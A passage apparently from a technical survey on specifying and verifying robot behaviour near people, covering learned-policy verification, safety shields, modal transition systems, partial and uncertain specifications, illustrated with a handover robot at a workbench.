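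When a robot can choose from more explanations of a person's behaviour, the correct one is less likely to be missing, but its absence is harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits the data fairly well. The robot then attributes the remaining mismatch to the person's clumsiness.

Later work has made the questions more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature. The robot explains which features the demonstrations left unclear and asks for more demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar information to correct the robot's belief and to direct the person's attention when the robot asks which of several behaviours they prefer. Both methods would help at the bench if the robot's features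 included distance from the worker's forearm but it had seen too few relevant handovers. Both assume a given list of candidate features, so neither would discover the forearm distance if it were missing from the list. *Asking Smarter Questions* allows a language model to propose the list from a description of the task, which probably produces a longer list than an engineer would write, but the list may still be incomplete.

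### What verification can establish about a learned policy

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a policy is an ordinary mathematical function. Engineers can try to verify it against a written rule, but its size makes this difficult. Manganaris and colleagues compare five families of methods.

| Method | What it can show | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | Any LTL formula | A simulated drone in two dimensions, with simplified motion |
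| Reachability analysis | Mainly that the robot reaches one region and avoids another; in some work also STL formulas | Mostly small simulated systems such as drones and simplified cars; more complex navigation with approximate methods |
| Certificate functions | That the robot stays in a safe region or settles near a target | The most scalable of the three methods that aim at proofs |
| Run-time monitoring | That an error is occurring or about to occur | Real tasks with one and two robot arms |
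| Falsification | That a violation exists | Driving systems with learned perception |

Discrete abstraction divides the continuous world into a finite number of states and applies model checking. It supports the richest rules, but the number of states grows very quickly, and a division that accurately represents the world is rarely available.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the robot could get into. Suppose the arm is 40 to 42 cm from the shared zone, and from there the policy moves it 8 to 10 cm closer in the next step. A simple tool combines the extremes and computes a new distance of 30 to 34 cm. But if the policy moves the arm 8 cm when it is 40 cm away and 10 cm when it is 42 cm away, the arm ends up 32 cm away in both cases. The tool has turned an uncertainty of 2 cm into one of 4 cm, and after several more steps the computed set may include the zone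 even though the arm never gets there. Newer tools approximate the policy network by a polynomial, which preserves much of the connection between distance and movement.

A certificate function replaces this step-by-step computation with a single number for each state. For an arm that has to stay out of an occupied zone, the number could be

B = v²/(2a) − d

where v is the arm's speed towards the zone, a its braking power and d its distance from the zone. B is the braking distance minus the available distance. At 100 cm/s, with braking of 250 cm/s² and 40 cm to go, B is −20 cm. If the engineer can prove that the policy never lets B rise from below zero to zero, the arm never enters the zone. For more complicated robots, engineers often train a second network to serve as B. Training tests the condition only at sampled states, so the certificate itself may be wrong in between. Some methods therefore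 use a solver to search for states where the condition fails.

Monitoring and falsification work on larger systems because they prove less. Most monitors that researchers have used on real robot arms look for known kinds of failure or unfamiliar states, or use a large vision-language model to detect whether something has gone wrong, rather than checking formulas. That model is another learned detector, with the same problems as the one for `holds`.

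A proof about fixed weights also stops applying when the robot learns again. If the policy changes every night, the engineer has to repeat the analysis after each change or show that the change does not affect the result.

### Why most LTL rules cannot be learned with a guarantee

Engineers can also use a formula as the training objective. An automaton tracks the run and rewards progress towards satisfying the formula, and the robot learns by trial and error. A "probably approximately correct" guarantee would be useful here. It would mean that, after a certain number of trials, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned policy satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible.

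Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer this for all environments unless the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. "The arm is still for the next two steps" is finitary, but none of the three bench rules is, since each begins with "always". Adding a sixty-second deadline to the delivery rule does not make it finitary, because the rule still covers every future request.

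Suppose the robot can hold a bracket with either of two grips. One has a probability p of permanently jamming the gripper at each handover, the other never jams it, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The objective is `G ¬jam`, meaning that the gripper never jams. If p is one in 100,000, the robot has only about a 1% chance of discovering the problem in a thousand handovers with the bad grip. Otherwise it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it is certain to violate the objective over an infinite run. A finite horizon makes the guarantee possible because, over a single shift of 400 handovers, the bad grip jams with a probability of only 0.4%, so both grips are within 1% of the best.

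For a similar pair of environments, Yang and colleagues show that the number of samples N must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the robot needs at least 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 230,000 if p is 0.00001. The robot does not know p, and the number of samples it needs grows without limit as p approaches zero. In experiments, existing learning algorithms also needed far more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

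The theorem implies that no fixed number of successful trials can establish that a policy trained on an LTL formula is good, though it may be. The theorem does not apply when an engineer already has a correct model, because nothing then has to be learned from samples.

Researchers have relaxed the problem in several ways. The simplest is to limit the horizon, for example to one shift, which loses little at a bench where someone can inspect the gripper every evening. Another is to use a best-effort algorithm, which reports the smallest ε it can justify with the available data. In the worst case this is 1, a bound that holds for any policy.

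Another option is to assume something about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adds a parameter called the recurrence time, which is the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, settled into a group of states it can never leave and visited each of them twice. Given this number, the algorithm needs a manageable number of samples. It treats every action it has rarely tried as certain to succeed, which makes the robot try it, and stops when its policy relies only on well-tried actions. Exploring this way is reasonable in a simulator but would be reckless beside a person.

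The extra parameter, the recurrence time, provides much of the missing information. For the bad grip with p = 0.00001 and ε = 0.05, it is about 300,000 handovers, so anyone who knows this number already has a good idea of how rare jams are. Perez and colleagues also give an upper limit on the recurrence time based on the smallest transition probability in the model, but for ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is about 600 billion steps.

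The remaining approach changes the meaning of the formula. Manganaris and colleagues see promise in a discounted version of LTL, in which later events count for less. Perez and colleagues caution that its meaning differs significantly from that of ordinary LTL. Under a discounted stopping rule, hitting the worker's hand after a thousand handovers would be a smaller violation than hitting it on the first. Such discounting may be acceptable for productivity, but it is hard to justify for injuries.

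### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that receives camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces robot movements. A worker could tell such a robot, "Hand me the bracket, but keep away from my left hand." The words about the left hand are part of the model's input, and they make some movements more likely and others less likely, depending on the training data. A constraint in the handover controller of Kshirsagar and colleagues, by contrast, rules out every movement that violates it.

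Some policies take an encoded temporal-logic formula as input instead of words. The formula is precise, but the network is not guaranteed to satisfy it. Manganaris and colleagues note that these methods give up the formula's formal soundness in exchange for versatility.

Current verification tools mostly cannot prove properties of the network itself. Many handle only networks of modest depth and simple structure, whereas advanced robot policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, or diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise. Manganaris and colleagues report early attempts to analyse such networks but say the networks are often opaque to current tools.

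Testing is therefore needed to find out how reliably a robot obeys an instruction near people. Benchmarks can expose failures. In HRIBench, for example, robots often kept to their original plan after a person had disrupted it. Showing that failures are rare takes thousands of trials, as it does for the hold detector, and new tests may be needed if the instruction is reworded or the model is retrained.

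A more promising approach is to enforce the constraint outside the network. One method in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues translates an instruction into LTL and then into an automaton, and lets the planner choose only actions on paths that the automaton accepts. A mistranslation can still forbid the wrong actions, and Tumova and colleagues mention work on guarantees for the translation. A shield checks each proposed action just before the arm carries it out. It can enforce a rule such as the stopping rule on any network, provided that its hand detector works and the arm can still brake in time.

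## Partial specifications: what is required, allowed and left undecided

A shield enforces only the rules it contains. The three rules for the bench do not specify which path the arm takes, how fast it moves in an empty zone or whether the robot speaks to the worker. Some gaps like these are harmless, but others can make a proof worthless.

### Five kinds of incompleteness

People call a specification incomplete for at least five reasons, which have different consequences for a guarantee.

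| What is missing | Example at the bench | Does it threaten a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Detail left out on purpose | The model ignores the weight of the part. | Only if the detail affects whether a run complies. |
| Behaviour left free | The rules do not fix the arm's path. | No, because the proof covers every path. |
| A missing assumption | Nobody has written down how fast hands move. | Yes, if the proof relies on it. |
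| A parameter not yet known | Nobody has measured what contact force this worker can bear. | Only if the proof needs a particular value. |
| An ambiguous phrase | "The worker is ready." | Yes, because the proof covers only one reading. |

Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish leaving out unnecessary detail from failing to represent the system faithfully. An engineer can safely leave out a detail by making the model allow more behaviour than the real robot can produce. If the model ignores weight, it should allow every braking time up to that of the heaviest part. The model's runs then include every real run, so a proof about the model also applies to the robot. However, the extra behaviour can cause false alarms, such as a counterexample in which an empty gripper brakes as slowly as a full one. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention an infusion pump whose incomplete specification caused a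 false alarm that took a "much more complex" specification to remove.

A synthesis tool reveals some missing assumptions when it reports that no controller can meet the specification, as with the warehouse robot and its moving walls. An assumption built into a hand-made model triggers no such report. If hands in the model never move faster than one metre per second, the proof depends on that limit even if nobody has written it down. An ambiguous phrase can also go unnoticed, because the proof is correct for the reading the engineer happened to choose.

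Unknown parameters are easier to deal with. If the maximum contact force the worker can bear is somewhere between 100 and 150 newtons, proving that the arm never exceeds 100 newtons is enough, whatever value is measured. The engineer could also assign probabilities to the possible values, but the guarantee would then be only probabilistic.

Leaving behaviour unspecified does not invalidate the proof, but people may do so either because they don't care about the behaviour or because they haven't decided yet. An LTL formula looks the same in both cases because it doesn't mention the behaviour. Engineers who want to settle a design in stages need a notation that shows what is still undecided.

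### Must and may

A transition system is a set of states connected by labelled steps, called transitions. In 1988, Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen extended it to the modal transition system, which *Refinement for Transition Systems with Responses* (2012) describes as a basic model for specifying systems stepwise. Every finished system has to include the transitions marked "must" and can include or omit those marked "may". All other transitions are forbidden.

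*On the specification of modal systems* (2024) defines a modal transition system as a triple (P, →◇, →□), where P is the set of states, →◇ the may transitions and →□ the must transitions. →□ is a subset of →◇ because a specification has to allow whatever it requires. In the table below, "may" refers only to transitions that are not also must transitions.

When the arm hands a part to a worker at the bench, the engineer wants it to stop for a hand and forbids it to release the part before the worker has gripped it. Nobody has decided whether the robot should say something before it lets go.

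| State | Transition | Next state | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: The arm carries a part towards the zone. | `reach`: a hand enters the sensor strip | 1 | must |
| 1: The sensor has detected the hand. | `stop`: the arm stops and holds the part out | 2 | must |
| 2: The arm waits. | `grip`: the worker takes hold | 3 | must |
| 3: The worker has hold of the part. | `speak`: the robot says "Got it?" | 4 | may |
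| 3: The worker has hold of the part. | `release`: the gripper opens | 5 | must |
| 4: The robot has spoken. | `release`: the gripper opens | 5 | must |
| 5: The worker has the part. | `leave`: the hand withdraws and the arm fetches the next part | 0 | must |

The arm has to stop in state 1 because `stop` is the only transition there. It cannot let go early because states 0, 1 and 2 have no `release` transition. The worker's steps, `reach`, `grip` and `leave`, are must transitions because no design decision can remove them.

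A refinement settles open questions by removing may transitions or turning them into must transitions. To check that a system Q refines a system P, the engineer looks for a relation R between their states that includes the pair of starting states. Whenever R relates a state p of P to a state q of Q, two conditions have to hold:

- For every must transition from p to some p′, Q has a must transition with the same label from q to some q′, and R relates p′ to q′.
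- For every may transition from q to some q′, P has a may transition with the same label from p to some p′, and R relates p′ to q′.

Deleting `speak` from the bench model satisfies both conditions. Deleting `stop` violates the first, and adding a `release` to state 2 violates the second. The last two changes would be revisions, because they alter something already settled.

A completion is a refinement in which every may transition is also a must transition, so no choices are left open. *Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) calls such a system an implementation. The bench model has one completion without `speak`, one with it, and others besides, because a completion can have more states than the partial model. For example, a robot might speak during a worker's first handover and stay silent in later ones. Its model would contain two versions of state 3, and R would relate the original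 state 3 to both.

### Three verdicts

A property of a partial model can be true in every completion, false in every completion, or dependent on the choices still to be made.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never releases a part before the worker grips it. | True in every completion | No state before `grip` allows `release`. |
| The robot speaks in every handover before the worker grips the part. | False in every completion | No state before `grip` allows `speak`. |
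| The robot never speaks. | Depends on the choice | State 3 allows `speak` but does not require it. |

Two ordinary model checks are enough to find these verdicts. The engineer first checks the model with all its may transitions. If the property holds there, it holds in every completion. Otherwise, the engineer checks the model with only its must transitions. If the property fails there too, it fails in every completion, since every completion contains the run that violates it. If it holds, the verdict depends on which may transitions are kept, because both models are completions and the property fails in the first but holds in the second.

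A property proved for every run of the partial model, with all its may transitions included, still holds after refinement, because refinement never adds a run. A liveness property could fail, however, if removing may transitions left a state with no way out and the robot got stuck there before the required event happened. This can't happen at the bench, where every state has a must transition.

The notation can also rule out a design by accident. Suppose the engineer later wants the robot to speak before every release. No completion satisfies this requirement, because `release` is a must transition in state 3, so the robot can always let go without speaking. If the engineer makes both transitions in state 3 optional, a completion could omit both, and the worker and robot would hold the part forever. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) describes disjunctive modal transition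 systems, which solve this problem because they can require at least one of several transitions, here `speak` or `release`, without specifying which.

Refinement is also transitive, so an engineer who refines a design ten times only needs to compare each version with the previous one. The comparison using R never accepts a false refinement, but it can miss a true one if a state has two transitions with the same label, which no state in the bench model has.

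### A vacuum cleaner with undecided details

In *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018) attach the uncertainty to propositions instead of transitions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four states: off, idle, moving and cleaning. In each state, a proposition is true, false or unknown. The designer hasn't decided whether the robot draws dust while it moves, so that proposition is unknown in the moving state. Their tool, TOrPEDO, checks four rules.

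| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The robot is on before it moves. | True |
| If the robot is on and not moving, it draws dust. | False |
| The robot draws dust only when it has reached the cleaning site. | Depends on the choice |
| The robot moves before it draws dust. | Depends on the choice |

If the verdict is false, the tool returns a run that breaks the rule, here one in which the robot idles for ever. If the verdict is true, it returns the part of the model the proof depends on, so the designer knows which part not to change. If the verdict depends on the choice, it returns both a possible violation and the conditions under which the rule may still hold.

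The designer repairs the second rule by making the robot move when it is idle. This revision changes a value that the proof of the first rule depends on, so the first rule has to be checked again. It still holds, because the robot is already on when it is idle. The designer could just as well have dropped the second rule, since an owner may want a robot that waits quietly.

TOrPEDO may answer "unknown" even when all completions agree, because it evaluates a formula piece by piece. It ranks the values as false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" leaves "unknown" as it is. Suppose nobody has decided whether a lamp at the bench is on while the arm holds out a part, and two people have written a condition for each case:

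`(lamp ∧ stopped) ∨ (¬lamp ∧ stopped)`

The arm has stopped, so `stopped` is true and the formula is true whether the lamp is on or off. In the piecewise evaluation, however, `lamp` is unknown, so both `lamp ∧ stopped` and the second half are unknown, and so is the whole formula. This evaluation does not account for `lamp` having the same value in both places.

The alternative, which Menghi and colleagues call the thorough semantics, considers all completions. It gives the right answer but can take a lot of computation, since twenty unknown values have about a million combinations. When the piecewise method returns "true" or "false", the result is always correct, so an engineer can use it first and examine the completions only when it returns "unknown". An "unknown" result can also help show which decision is needed. In the worked example of *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial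 models* (2017), the result depends on the value of a single proposition in two states.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Even when the specification is complete, a monitor needs the three verdicts of Amjad and colleagues (true, false and undecided), because it has observed only part of the run. For example, if the worker asks for a part at the start of a run and the robot correctly hands it over after 70 seconds, the verdict on that request is undecided before the handover.

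| Formula | After 30 s | After 61 s | After 70 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F delivery` | undecided | undecided | true |
| `F[0,60] delivery` | undecided | false | false |
| `G(release ⇒ holds)` | undecided | undecided | undecided |

When the specification is partial as well, "undecided" can mean two things. After the robot has said "Got it?", the monitor may report that the release rule is undecided, because the robot could still drop a later part. The specification may also leave undecided whether the robot was allowed to speak. Watching the robot for longer may settle whether it follows the release rule, but people have to decide whether it was allowed to speak. If the monitor reports both in the same way, the engineer may keep waiting when a decision is needed.

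Since a monitor reports a violation only after it has happened, preventing one takes a component that acts earlier.

### A fixed safety core around a free policy

Engineers who cannot complete a specification can write a few safety rules and leave everything else to the policy. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. The paper's own method uses a shield to enforce the rules and repairs those rules during operation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute a shield automatically from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings.

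As in synthesis, the algorithm sets up a game between the robot and its surroundings and removes every state from which the surroundings can force a violation. The states that remain form the winning region W. While the robot runs, the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W. If g is the current state, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, the allowed actions are

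{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Suppose each turn at the bench lasts 0.1 seconds. Let h be the smallest number of turns in which a hand could reach the shared zone. The sensor strip is 30 cm wide and hands move at most one metre per second, so h is 3 when no hand is in the strip and 0 when a hand is in the zone. Let k be the number of turns the arm needs to stop, from 0 at rest to 4 at top speed. In each turn, the hand can reduce h by at most one, and then the arm brakes, keeps its speed or speeds up, which changes k by −1, 0 or +1.

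The stopping rule forbids every state with h = 0 and k > 0. The algorithm removes these states and then works backwards:

1. If h = 1, the hand can arrive in the next turn, and the arm can reduce k by only one. The algorithm removes the states with k of 2 or more.
2. If h = 2, the hand can move to h = 1, where k must be at most 1. The algorithm removes the states with k of 3 or more.
3. If h = 3, the same reasoning removes the state with k = 4.
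4. Another round removes nothing, so W contains exactly the states with k ≤ h.

Suppose that k = 2 and a hand moves from h = 3 to h = 2. The policy proposes to speed up, which would make k = 3. The shield blocks this because 3 is greater than 2, but it would allow the arm to keep its speed or brake. If the arm sped up, a monitor would report no violation, but the hand could arrive two turns later, when the arm would still need one more turn to stop.

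The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the policy chooses it. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay in place after training, because the policy may have learned to propose unsafe actions that the shield always replaced.

The shield provably blocks an action only when this is necessary under the model. In one example, a valve fills a 100-litre tank at up to two litres per second and has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve can close, filling the tank. Computing the shield means solving a game with 602 states, which takes less than a second.

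### A shielded arm beside a simulated person

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies the idea to a six-joint arm. The arm's continuous movements cannot be modelled as a small game, so the shield checks each step during the movement. Every 4 milliseconds, it computes all the space the person could reach before the arm stops, assuming that none of the person's joints moves faster than two metres per second. The arm takes its next step only if it can then brake without entering that space. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking movement that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, the guarantee has no time limit.

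In the simulation, the arm stood on a desk while a person walked up and worked with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. In the second, the person blocked the direct path.

| Result | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions: dangerous collisions | about 20% of runs | none |
| Random positions: arm reached its goal | about 65% of runs | about 65% of runs |
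| Blocked path: dangerous collisions | about 25% of runs late in training | none |
| Blocked path: what the policy learned | It did not learn to reach the goal. | It learned to move around the person. |

In the first experiment, about 10% of the shielded runs ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, and in another 25% the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn its task under a shield, but weaker evidence of safety, because all the human movement came from one recording, with small random changes in position and starting time. The safety claim depends mainly on the proof, which in turn depends on the speed limit and on accurate measurements of the person.

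Without a shield, a policy can score well and still be unsafe. In a grid-world test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded policy earned a reasonable reward but broke the rule against entering lava throughout training. Policies whose shields limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% broke the rule only a few times.

### Is a safety core enough?

Even with a shield, engineers must still specify how the robot's surroundings can behave, because the shield requires a model of them. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement their method's main disadvantage, although they consider it unavoidable. The model does not need correct probabilities, but it must include every transition that the surroundings can make. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) explicitly assumes that the probabilities are unknown but that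 no possible transition is missing.

At the bench, a hand moving at two metres per second can go from h = 3 to h = 1 in one turn, which the model excludes. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues then counts the robot as having won the game, because the guarantee covers only surroundings that behave like the model. A shield built exactly this way would allow every action from then on, so an engineer should add an emergency stop for any observation the model excludes.

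A robot can try to learn the missing model, but the shield then depends on the quality of the data. If a gripper has held 100 parts without slipping, a single best estimate puts the chance of a slip at zero, although the true value could easily be 2%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore bases the shield on a set of possible probabilities, and shows that shields based on single estimates can violate safety. Collecting the data is also risky. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that some violations during training may be unavoidable, because cautious exploration may miss a better or safer policy.

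When the shield has to work with probabilities, checking each action separately is not enough, because small risks add up over a shift. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields whose decisions also depend on earlier events in the run. Perception errors weaken the guarantee too. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) guarantees safety only with a certain probability and for a limited number of steps.

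A shield can also block useful help. The bench shield never lets the arm reach top speed, even when the worker is at lunch, because the strip gives only three turns of warning. A shield that stops the arm before any contact makes some handovers impossible. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated collaboration tasks, therefore includes a mode that allows contact but first slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second. At that speed, the last 10 centimetres of a handover take 20 seconds.

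*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows faster contact when the person's body part is free to move away than when it could be clamped. The paper cites experiments in which people could safely bear up to 20 times more force when they were free to move away. Its safety shield predicts which kind of contact is possible and keeps the arm's energy below the injury limit for that contact and body part. In experiments, the robot performed significantly better than under earlier safety methods and stayed below the injury limits.

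This more permissive shield relies on more assumptions being correct. Thumm and colleagues mention 1.6 metres per second as a possible speed limit for body parts. Under that limit, a hand moving at 1.8 metres per second would violate this shield's assumptions but not those of the 2022 shield. They also criticise a draft of ISO 10218-2 for treating any contact at less than 0.25 metres per second as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the permitted force even at that speed. The robot could therefore hurt someone even if a shield enforced this limit perfectly.

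The policy may also perform poorly when a safety mechanism overrides its actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a safety filter can push a vision-language-action model into situations that its demonstrations did not cover, and uses more varied demonstrations to prepare the model for them. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy that could move the arm away from the person needed fewer interventions and moved more smoothly than one whose shield could only stop the arm.

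Finally, a shield does not prevent harms that nobody has listed. The bench shield would let the arm hand over a blade with the sharp edge first, or stack castings where they will fall on the worker's foot. Even stopping can cause harm. A stationary arm can pin a hand to the bench, and a robot supporting a walking patient might let them fall if it stopped. Thumm and colleagues limit the force of the initial impact and rely on a separate mechanism to relieve lasting pressure.

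Some newer systems try to identify hazards themselves. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model names the hazard at the start, a detector locates it, and the shield keeps the arm outside an ellipsoid around it. The engineer doesn't have to list every dangerous object, but the shield does not avoid anything the model fails to name. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that absolute guarantees are still hard to establish for such methods in complex environments without a model.

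A fixed core is therefore a good way to prevent a few well-understood physical harms when the robot has a safe way to stop. It cannot replace the rest of the specification, such as the delivery rule.

### Requirements that a robot can satisfy partly

Outside the safety core, engineers may prefer requirements that the robot can satisfy to varying degrees. Jon Whittle and colleagues presented the language RELAX for this purpose in 2009. Engineers first decide which requirements must always hold and which the system may relax when conditions are bad. They rewrite the second group with phrases such as "as early as possible" or "as many as possible". A fuzzy temporal logic defines these phrases precisely and gives each requirement a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Engineers also record which uncertain features of the surroundings matter and how the system can observe them.

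At the bench, the stopping rule would always have to hold, and the delivery rule could become "The robot shall deliver the part as early as possible after a request." The engineer might let the degree of satisfaction fall evenly from 1 for an immediate delivery to 0 after 120 seconds. A delivery after 30 seconds then scores 0.75. If a hand blocks the zone and delays the delivery to 85 seconds, it scores about 0.29. Under a strict limit of 60 seconds, this delivery would count as a violation, just like no delivery, so finishing the job would not improve the robot's score.

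A guarantee still needs a threshold. Promising a degree of at least 0.5 is the same as promising delivery within 60 seconds. The degrees are useful mainly for choosing among runs that all meet the limit or all miss it. Someone also has to choose how quickly the degree falls, and workers may disagree about that. Tumova and colleagues mention methods that learn the thresholds in STL formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, which could help find a suitable curve.

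When several such requirements are joined by "and", fuzzy logic commonly gives the combination the lowest of their scores, as STL does with its margins. If timely delivery scores 0.3 and quiet operation 0.9, the combination scores 0.3, and making the robot quieter does not raise it. Weighted STL, which Tumova and colleagues also describe, lets engineers give some parts of a formula more importance than others.

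Relaxing a safety rule in this way would be dangerous. If the rule were "Keep the arm as far as possible from the worker's face", a distance of 2 cm could count as satisfying it to a low degree, and a robot in a crowded workspace might accept that distance. The engineer can instead keep a fixed minimum of 10 cm and relax only the requirement for distance beyond it.

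## Uncertain specifications: learning from people what is wanted

A partial specification leaves some behaviour undecided. If nobody has settled whether the robot at the bench should say "Got it?" before it lets go of a part, the robot complies whether or not it speaks. But if the worker can't stand the voice and the robot doesn't know this, there is a right answer, and the robot gets it wrong by speaking, even though no written rule forbids it.

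An uncertain specification describes such a case as a probability distribution over several candidate specifications, where P(φ) is the probability that the formula φ is what the person wants. For example, the robot might assign 70% to "never speak before a release" and 30% to "always speak before a release". Asking the worker would resolve this uncertainty. With a partial specification, the worker may not have an opinion to report and would first have to form one.

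These probabilities mean something different from the ones in the model of the welding cell. There the specification was fixed, and the uncertainty was about what the operator and the sensors would do. Here the robot may know exactly what will happen and still not know whether the worker will approve. If both are uncertain, the chance that the worker gets what they want is

Σ P(φ) × Pr(the run satisfies φ)

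where the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose the robot decides to stay silent, but a fault makes it speak in 1% of handovers. The chance that a handover is right is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or just under 70%. Repairing the fault raises this to exactly 70%, while finding out what the worker wants could raise it to 99%.

### From demonstrations to probabilities

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for short LTL formulas that explain a set of demonstrations. Because a formula that is true of every run would explain any demonstrations, they prefer formulas that the demonstrations satisfy and random behaviour does not. They measure how badly a run breaks a formula by counting the fewest steps they would have to delete for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. A run that breaks the stopping rule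 once in a shift is then much closer to compliance than one that breaks it every minute. The method returns formulas without probabilities, so it gives the robot no way to distinguish a near-certain formula from a guess.

Bayesian specification inference, which Ankit Shah and colleagues introduced in 2018, supplies the probabilities. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, summarise it and extend it. A task is non-Markov if the right next action depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present state, as it does when parts have to arrive in a certain order. The method has four ingredients:

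- The candidates are formulas built from three kinds of clause: something is true throughout, something happens eventually, or one thing happens before another.
- The prior is the probability of each candidate before any demonstration.
- The likelihood is a measure of how well a demonstration fits a candidate.
- The posterior is the probability of each candidate afterwards, which is proportional to prior times likelihood.

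The likelihood is higher for stricter formulas, provided the demonstration satisfies them. Each of a formula's N clauses can be true or false in a given run, which makes 2ᴺ combinations, and only one of these satisfies the whole formula. A run is therefore unlikely to satisfy a long formula by accident, so the method gives a candidate formula the weight 2ᴺ if the demonstration satisfies it and a very small weight ε if it does not.

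Suppose the worker shows the robot how to lay out a bracket and a packet of screws, and puts the bracket down first. Two candidates fit:

- Any order: `F bracket ∧ F screws`, with two clauses and a weight of 4
- Bracket first: `F bracket ∧ F screws ∧ (¬screws U bracket)`, with three clauses and a weight of 8

If both start at 50%, the probability of "bracket first" rises to 67% after one such demonstration, 80% after two and 89% after three. The prior matters while there is little data. If the engineer thinks order rarely matters and gives "bracket first" a prior of 10%, it reaches only 47% after three demonstrations.

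The calculation treats every demonstration as independent evidence. But the worker may put the bracket down first every time only because it lies nearer. In that case, five demonstrations contain hardly more information than one, yet the calculation raises the probability of "bracket first" from 50% to 97%.

### What it means to satisfy a belief

A run either satisfies a formula or does not, but it is less clear what it means to satisfy a probability distribution over formulas. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) proposes four criteria. Under each, a run gets +1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for a formula it violates.

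- Most likely: only the most probable formula counts.
- Maximum coverage: the robot adds up the scores for all candidates and ignores their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: the robot adds up the scores for all candidates, each multiplied by its probability.
- Chance constrained: an engineer chooses a risk level δ. The robot keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and adds up the weighted scores for these alone.

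Suppose the robot has to bring a bracket, a packet of screws and a casting, and has three candidates for the order:

- φ₁, with a probability of 0.6: the bracket comes before the screws.
- φ₂, with 0.25: the screws come before the bracket.
- φ₃, with 0.15: the screws come before both the bracket and the casting.

Plan A delivers the bracket, the casting and then the screws, which satisfies only φ₁. Plan B delivers the screws, the bracket and then the casting, which satisfies φ₂ and φ₃.

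| Criterion | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | −1 | A |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | B |
| Minimum regret | 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2 | −0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 = −0.2 | A |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 | −0.6 + 0.25 = −0.35 | A |

With δ = 0.3, the robot keeps φ₁ and φ₂, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, and drops φ₃.

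If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, a robot using "most likely" would still choose plan A, but one using minimum regret would switch to plan B, which would now have a 60% probability of being right. The chance-constrained robot would choose A at δ = 0.3, where it ignores φ₃, and B at δ = 0.2, where it has to include φ₃.

Two of the names are misleading. The minimum-regret score equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the plan satisfies the true formula, so this criterion picks the plan most likely to be right. The chance-constrained score limits the risk to δ only if the chosen plan satisfies every formula the robot has kept. In the table, δ is 0.3, but the robot chooses plan A, which it believes has a 40% probability of being wrong.

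Maximum coverage depends on how the list of formulas is written. φ₃ is a stricter version of φ₂, so the preference for early screws counts twice, and a third variant would count it again. In one of Shah and colleagues' test cases, this criterion makes the robot satisfy two formulas with a combined probability of 20% and violate the one with a probability of 80%. They recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts, where each formula is something a person actually wants and the robot should please as many people as it can. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, they recommend minimum regret.

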